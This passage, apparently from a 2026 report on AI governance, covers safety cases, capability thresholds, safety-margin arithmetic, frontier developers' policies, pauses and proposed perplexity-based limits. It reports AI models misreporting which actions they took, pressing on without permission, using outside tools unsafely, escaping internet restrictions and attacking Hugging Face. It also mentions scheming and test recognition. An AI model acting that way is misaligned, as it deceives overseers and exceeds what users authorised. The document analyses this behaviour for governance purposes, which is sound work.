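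Bloomfield and Rushby share the concern about confirmation bias and offer a stricter method, Assurance 2.0. Its users try to make the subclaims at each step logically imply the claim above them, so that any remaining uncertainty is visible in a subclaim instead of hidden in the reasoning. If a step depends on a method such as estimating a failure rate from tests, they must cite a theory of when that method works. They search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record each one, including those they have answered. They should accept the case only when they can find no credible doubt that would change the decision.

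The method also requires them to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds on whether the small model can cross the test networks. If it can't, the tests will certainly find no crossings. If it can, the first team of testers might still have a 40% chance of missing the ability. A clean result then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

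1 / 0.4 = 2.5

which raises the reviewer's confidence from 50% to only 71%. If the team were good enough to have just a 5% chance of missing the ability, the odds would be multiplied by 20 and confidence would rise to 95%. Both teams would report the same result, so a writer who asked only whether the evidence fitted the claim would treat them as equally convincing.

Assurance 2.0 makes weak reasoning easier to find, but it cannot supply a theory where none exists, as is still the case for red teaming. Someone who applies the method honestly would often have to leave the resulting doubt unresolved.

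### Could anyone write a convincing case for a dangerous model?

Greenblatt also doubts that companies will produce high-assurance cases, which would justify strong confidence that an AI more capable than the best human experts is safe. A developer would have to protect the model's weights from the most capable states and rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing other goals. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to secure its weights that well within about four years without crippling its productivity, and that it would be hard to gather enough evidence against scheming with known methods. He expects less demanding cases to have only a small influence on companies, especially on the less responsible ones.

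Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects more broadly to a rule that would make a company halt development if outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let progress continue, and he thinks they would probably approve dangerous models.

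Westover also thinks such a rule could take effect too late. Even if a company never released a dangerous model, someone could steal the model or the methods behind it. The rule could also discourage companies from running the tests in which models are most likely to misbehave. He would instead restrict AI research directly, for example by preventing companies from using models less than six months old in that research, while researchers develop a better science of risk assessment.

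The objection is strongest against using safety cases as the only way to slow AI development. Westover himself considers risk assessment important for deciding how fast AI should advance. A safety case can also be useful when it fails, because the missing evidence gives the company a specific reason to stop. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to exceed what users had authorised. The cancellation shows that safety evidence can stop a release. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if stopping were costly and disputed, because thezvi notes that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business for a model that would not have been good for users.

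In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among the safety engineers at York, attributes the difficulty to unsolved scientific problems. Engineers first define the boundary of the system they are responsible for, then argue that it is safe in a defined environment and mainly when people use it as intended. Long argues that with a highly capable AI system, each of these steps soon raises questions in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agency are. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem with boundaries, because the agents were acting through other organisations' computers, which no reasonable engineer would have included in the system.

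### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence from any industry that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, and Britain treats them as good practice. But the people who write and review them are not neutral judges, and critics have long argued that safety cases can create a false sense of security.

Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988. No platform in British waters has had a comparable disaster since. However, the public inquiry also led to a new regulator and many changes to equipment and working practices, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

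Major accidents are also too rare to show clearly whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry averages one major accident every ten years, and safety cases would halve that rate. Without them, the industry would average three accidents in 30 years and have about a 5% chance of none, so 30 years without an accident would be reasonably good evidence of an improvement. But even at the lower rate, the chance of an accident-free 30 years is only about 22%, so the record would usually not reveal this very valuable effect.

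Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying the reviewers. They could plant errors in a set of safety cases, such as a test that does not match the claim it supports, and count how many the reviewers find. A second group could review the same evidence without a structured argument, for comparison. This would test the main reason for using the method with frontier models, that an explicit argument makes mistakes easier to see, though it would not measure how many accidents safety cases prevent.

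## How can assurance be kept valid while the system changes?

A developer that can't forecast its models' capabilities two years ahead may still forecast them reasonably well two months ahead. Most safety policies for frontier models rely on this. The developer names a capability level at which a model would need stronger safeguards, tests its models repeatedly as they approach that level, and tries to have the safeguards ready before any model reaches it.

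### Short steps in place of a long forecast

The capability threshold is the level of capability at which a model would need new safeguards. The developer sets a trigger below this threshold and must begin work on the safeguards when a model passes the trigger. The gap between the trigger and the threshold is the safety margin. Once the new safeguards work, the developer sets a higher threshold and repeats the process.

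Short steps help because an error in a growth rate compounds. Suppose a developer believes that capability doubles every four months when it actually doubles every three. After t months, the true capability exceeds the forecast by a factor of

2^(t/3) / 2^(t/4) = 2^(t/12)

| Length of forecast | True capability compared with the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times |
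| 9 months | 1.7 times |
| 24 months | 4 times |

The developer is equally wrong about the growth rate in every row. The method still needs a forecast, but only over the time it takes to notice and respond to a change.

### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs six months to build new safeguards. In the worst case, capability passes the trigger the day after a test. The developer finds out three months later and has the safeguards six months after that, by which time capability has grown for nine months. The margin therefore has to be at least

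M = u × 2^((T + S)/d)

Here T is the time between tests, S is the time needed to build the safeguards, and d is the doubling time. The factor u allows for capability that the tests fail to bring out, and equals 1 if they miss nothing.

If capability doubles every four months, it grows 4.8 times in the nine months. With a doubling time of three months it grows eight times, and if the tests also reveal only half of what the model can do, the margin has to be 16. Suppose the developer expects serious danger at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of skilled work. It would then have to set the trigger at these levels:

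| Doubling time | Capability the tests miss | Margin | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | None | 2.4 | 66 hours |
| 4 months | None | 4.8 | 34 hours |
| 3 months | None | 8 | 20 hours |
| 3 months | A factor of 2 | 16 | 10 hours |

Suppose a developer assumes that capability doubles every four months and sets its trigger at 34 hours. If the true doubling time is three months, capability reaches 160 hours less than seven months after the trigger, more than two months before the safeguards are ready. If the tests also understate the model's horizon by half, its real horizon is already 67 hours when the measured one reaches 34, and the safeguards arrive more than five months late.

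The margin a developer needs depends on forecast error. A developer that wants no more than a 5% chance of being late should use a doubling time that it thinks has only a 5% chance of being too long, not its median estimate. If its median estimate is four months and the cautious estimate is three, it needs a margin of eight instead of 4.8.

The factor u is harder to estimate. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the first version of that policy, from 2023. He argued that no test team can bring out a model's full capabilities the way internet users will after release, so developers should set thresholds on the assumption that others will bring out more than the testers did.

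Building safeguards in advance reduces the margin more than testing more often does. In the last row of the table, monthly tests would cut the margin from 16 to about 10, while keeping quarterly tests and building the safeguards in advance would cut it to 4. However, the developer would then pay early for safeguards it might never need, and would have to design them for a model it had not yet seen.

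The formula also assumes that capability grows steadily and that someone can measure it. A change of harness can raise a score immediately, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. No testing schedule protects against such a jump, so u has to cover it. METR's measurements had a 16-hour ceiling in May 2026, and only the last of the four triggers in the table was below it.

### The rules in force in late 2026

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, eight stated conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to bringing out a model's full capabilities during tests. The most common thresholds concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

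OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A High capability would amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one would open new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, but a Critical model needs them during development, even if no release is planned. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes these decisions and can reject the recommendations of an internal group of safety leaders, while a board committee provides oversight. Reasoning training lets OpenAI improve models between major training runs, so the company relies on automated tests that it can repeat often and uses slower expert studies to check that those tests measure the right things.

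A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI treats a one-time test of capability as a lower bound, in effect accepting that u is greater than one. It also says that it adds safety margins, for example by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. For each model whose risk it accepts, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold, which is close to the "expiry" line of a guarantee.

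These margins rest on judgement. The framework's highest cyber tier describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal. Nobody can calculate what fraction of that level a given model has reached. METR notes that xAI and the start-up Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on benchmark scores instead. A margin can be calculated from a score, but its reliability depends on how closely the benchmark tracks the danger.

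The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring the calculation. As METR quotes the Code, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out the model's full capability, and for people getting around the safeguards. These three allowances correspond roughly to the growth term, to u, and to the chance that the safeguards fail when the developer needs them.

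Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The Code prescribes no formula or minimum size for the margin. But because a company has to write down both its forecast and its margin, a regulator can compare them with the outcome a year later.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions tied each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards. Anthropic built the new version around roadmaps, which set out its plans for better safeguards, and periodic risk reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. Risk reports can cover risks that Anthropic didn't foresee when it set the thresholds. But this approach also leaves more to the company's judgement, because it has fewer fixed points at which an outsider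 could say Anthropic should have acted.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with a narrower version of this problem. A company that retrains software for reading X-rays normally needs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review any significant change. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, the company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a list of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

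The file assistant could have such a plan. Its developer might be allowed to install a new version of the model after 3,000 fresh sessions without a violation, but would need a new review before giving the assistant internet access. This partly solves the problem of guarantees lapsing at every update, because everybody has agreed beforehand which evidence will renew them.

The FDA can approve changes in advance because the company knows what those changes will do. An X-ray reader that learns from a new make of scanner still does the same job. A frontier developer can list the changes it plans to make to a model's training, but not the abilities that will result. A change control plan might therefore suit small updates to a frontier model, with a rule excluding any version that passes a capability trigger.

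In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues propose keeping the safety case itself up to date with software that links its claims to measured indicators and alerts the developer when one leaves its permitted range. They take these indicators from UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, and demonstrate the method on a safety case template for cyberattack capabilities.

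In the invented water company case, the fifth subclaim was that nobody would make the model more capable than the tested version within 12 months. A suitable indicator would be the best result anyone has published with the model on similar networks. If a hobbyist's new scaffolding beat the tested version in March, the subclaim would fail then rather than at the next annual review. But an indicator covers only assumptions the writers thought to include, and Cârlan and colleagues accept that the software can't fix an argument that was wrong from the start.

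### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model.

A developer with the testing and building times in the worked example would have needed up to nine months. Even if it had started building safeguards for the Critical level on the day it released its first High model, six months of work would have left less than a month to spare. The actual deadline was earlier, because OpenAI's policy requires those safeguards while a Critical model is still in development.

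On 7 August, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face about four weeks earlier, and the company strengthened its containment only after that attack. The threshold was a better guide to when Astra was safe to release than to when OpenAI's own test systems had become inadequate.

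OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, without proof that it had reached that level, so the seven months do not measure how fast the models' hacking ability grew. If the model was somewhat weaker than its rating, the real gap between the two levels was even shorter.

### A version that behaved worse

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of problems that capability thresholds would not have caught. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had and hadn't taken. Jain also said it was more likely to press on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

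GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month before. A company would have been wrong to assume that the new version would behave acceptably because the last one did and the update was small. Evidence about a model's disposition therefore goes out of date quickly. Abilities rarely disappear from one version to the next, so a developer can usually assume that a new model is at least as capable as the old one. It can't assume that the new model is at least as honest, so it has to test honesty again each time.

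OpenAI tested again and acted on the results, much as a company with a change control plan would reject an update that failed its protocol. It hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which suggests it blames the later training more than the pretraining. The EU Code would let a developer build such findings into its risk tiers, which may cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

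This case supports repeated testing, but only for faults that tests can reveal, because a version that had become better at recognising tests might have passed.

### Pauses, and the pledge that Anthropic dropped

When the margin proves too small, a developer can stop increasing capability until its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. It paused again in September, after a model in training got past its internet restrictions. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

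In both cases at OpenAI, something had already gone wrong. A threshold is supposed to stop work before that happens.

A pause also slows capability growth less than one might expect. If a company's capability doubles every three months and a pause stops that growth completely, a two-week pause prevents growth of about 11% and a six-week pause about 38%. In practice some research continues, so the real effect is probably smaller. The benefit comes from the work staff finish during the pause.

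In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed that promise from version 3 of its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reason was that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace and loses its influence on how the industry develops. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that prompts an alarm. The two positions are compatible, because a pause by one company may do little to reduce the total risk, and a pledge with an exception for competition may be weakest when a pause would matter most.

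OpenAI's policy also has an exception that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out.

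Although it had not pledged to slow down, Anthropic decided in November to postpone the pretraining of its next frontier model from that month to January. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay and said he would extend it if safety or security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Outsiders can't base plans on these measures, though, because Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

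### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, relax that limit as safeguards and human abilities improve, and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. If every developer stopped at the same level, a careful one would lose nothing by stopping. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow.

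As a yardstick OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and its logarithm is the same quantity as the pretraining loss that scaling laws describe. Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published OpenAI's own scores, which it measures on its internal code. Lower scores are better:

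| Log-perplexity | What happened at that level |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects major new abilities but doesn't know which |

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a certain score until they can monitor models better, for example with a method that replaces reading the models' chain of thought. OpenAI agrees that the first threshold should depend on monitoring, since models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

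Developers could compare a planned training run with a limit on perplexity before starting it, because they can predict a model's loss before a large run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. With a threshold for hacking ability, they have to train the model first. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure for such limits. Another METR employee prefers a perplexity limit to a limit on training compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

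But perplexity misses everything that developers add after pretraining, as Pachocki concedes. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Between those releases, reasoning training led to o3 and its jump on FrontierMath. A limit based on perplexity alone would have permitted this progress.

Companies would also struggle to compare their scores. Each uses its own data and its own way of dividing text into pieces, and both affect the result. Even within OpenAI, a change after GPT-4 in how it divides text may have distorted the trend. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph results from how the data was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, and suggests starting with comparisons between models of one family. The Greek technology site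 InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, adds that outsiders cannot verify the published figures because they come from private code.

No one knows the lowest possible loss, which makes it hard to set a margin. If the minimum is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.65, the same step removes 55% and may bring a much larger gain in ability. Pachocki expects small improvements to matter more as models get closer to the minimum.

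The hardest problem is that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, agree on this. A developer could stop at 0.70 and discover that the dangerous ability had already appeared at 0.72. Perplexity is easy to forecast, unlike the results of a hacking test, but it is harder to interpret. OpenAI's suggestion to use it with other evaluations is therefore sensible, but developers would have to rely mainly on the other evaluations to identify danger.

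### Limits set by law

Amodei (2026) called for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI's role in improving AI, and a rule that ties capability to safety. He made the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published hours before OpenAI's proposal, and rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

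Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the last of these, in which regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He gives no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to publish its own perplexity scores, and complains that the company has not named a concrete measure to use instead.

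The speed limit is more definite. After a much more capable model appears, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares this limit to a control rod in a reactor. In the margin formula, the wait gives a developer up to three extra months to test the model and build safeguards before the model speeds up its own replacement. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which would allow some urgent tests but is far shorter than the six months assumed for new safeguards in the worked example.

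Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but expects that a company could easily evade the risk assessments by writing a report that met the legal requirements and revealed little.

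Enforcement is also unsettled. Amodei wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that broke a voluntary promise could endanger the public. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce its limits. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) had argued two weeks earlier that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. Leicht expects governments to attempt it anyway, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one by then.
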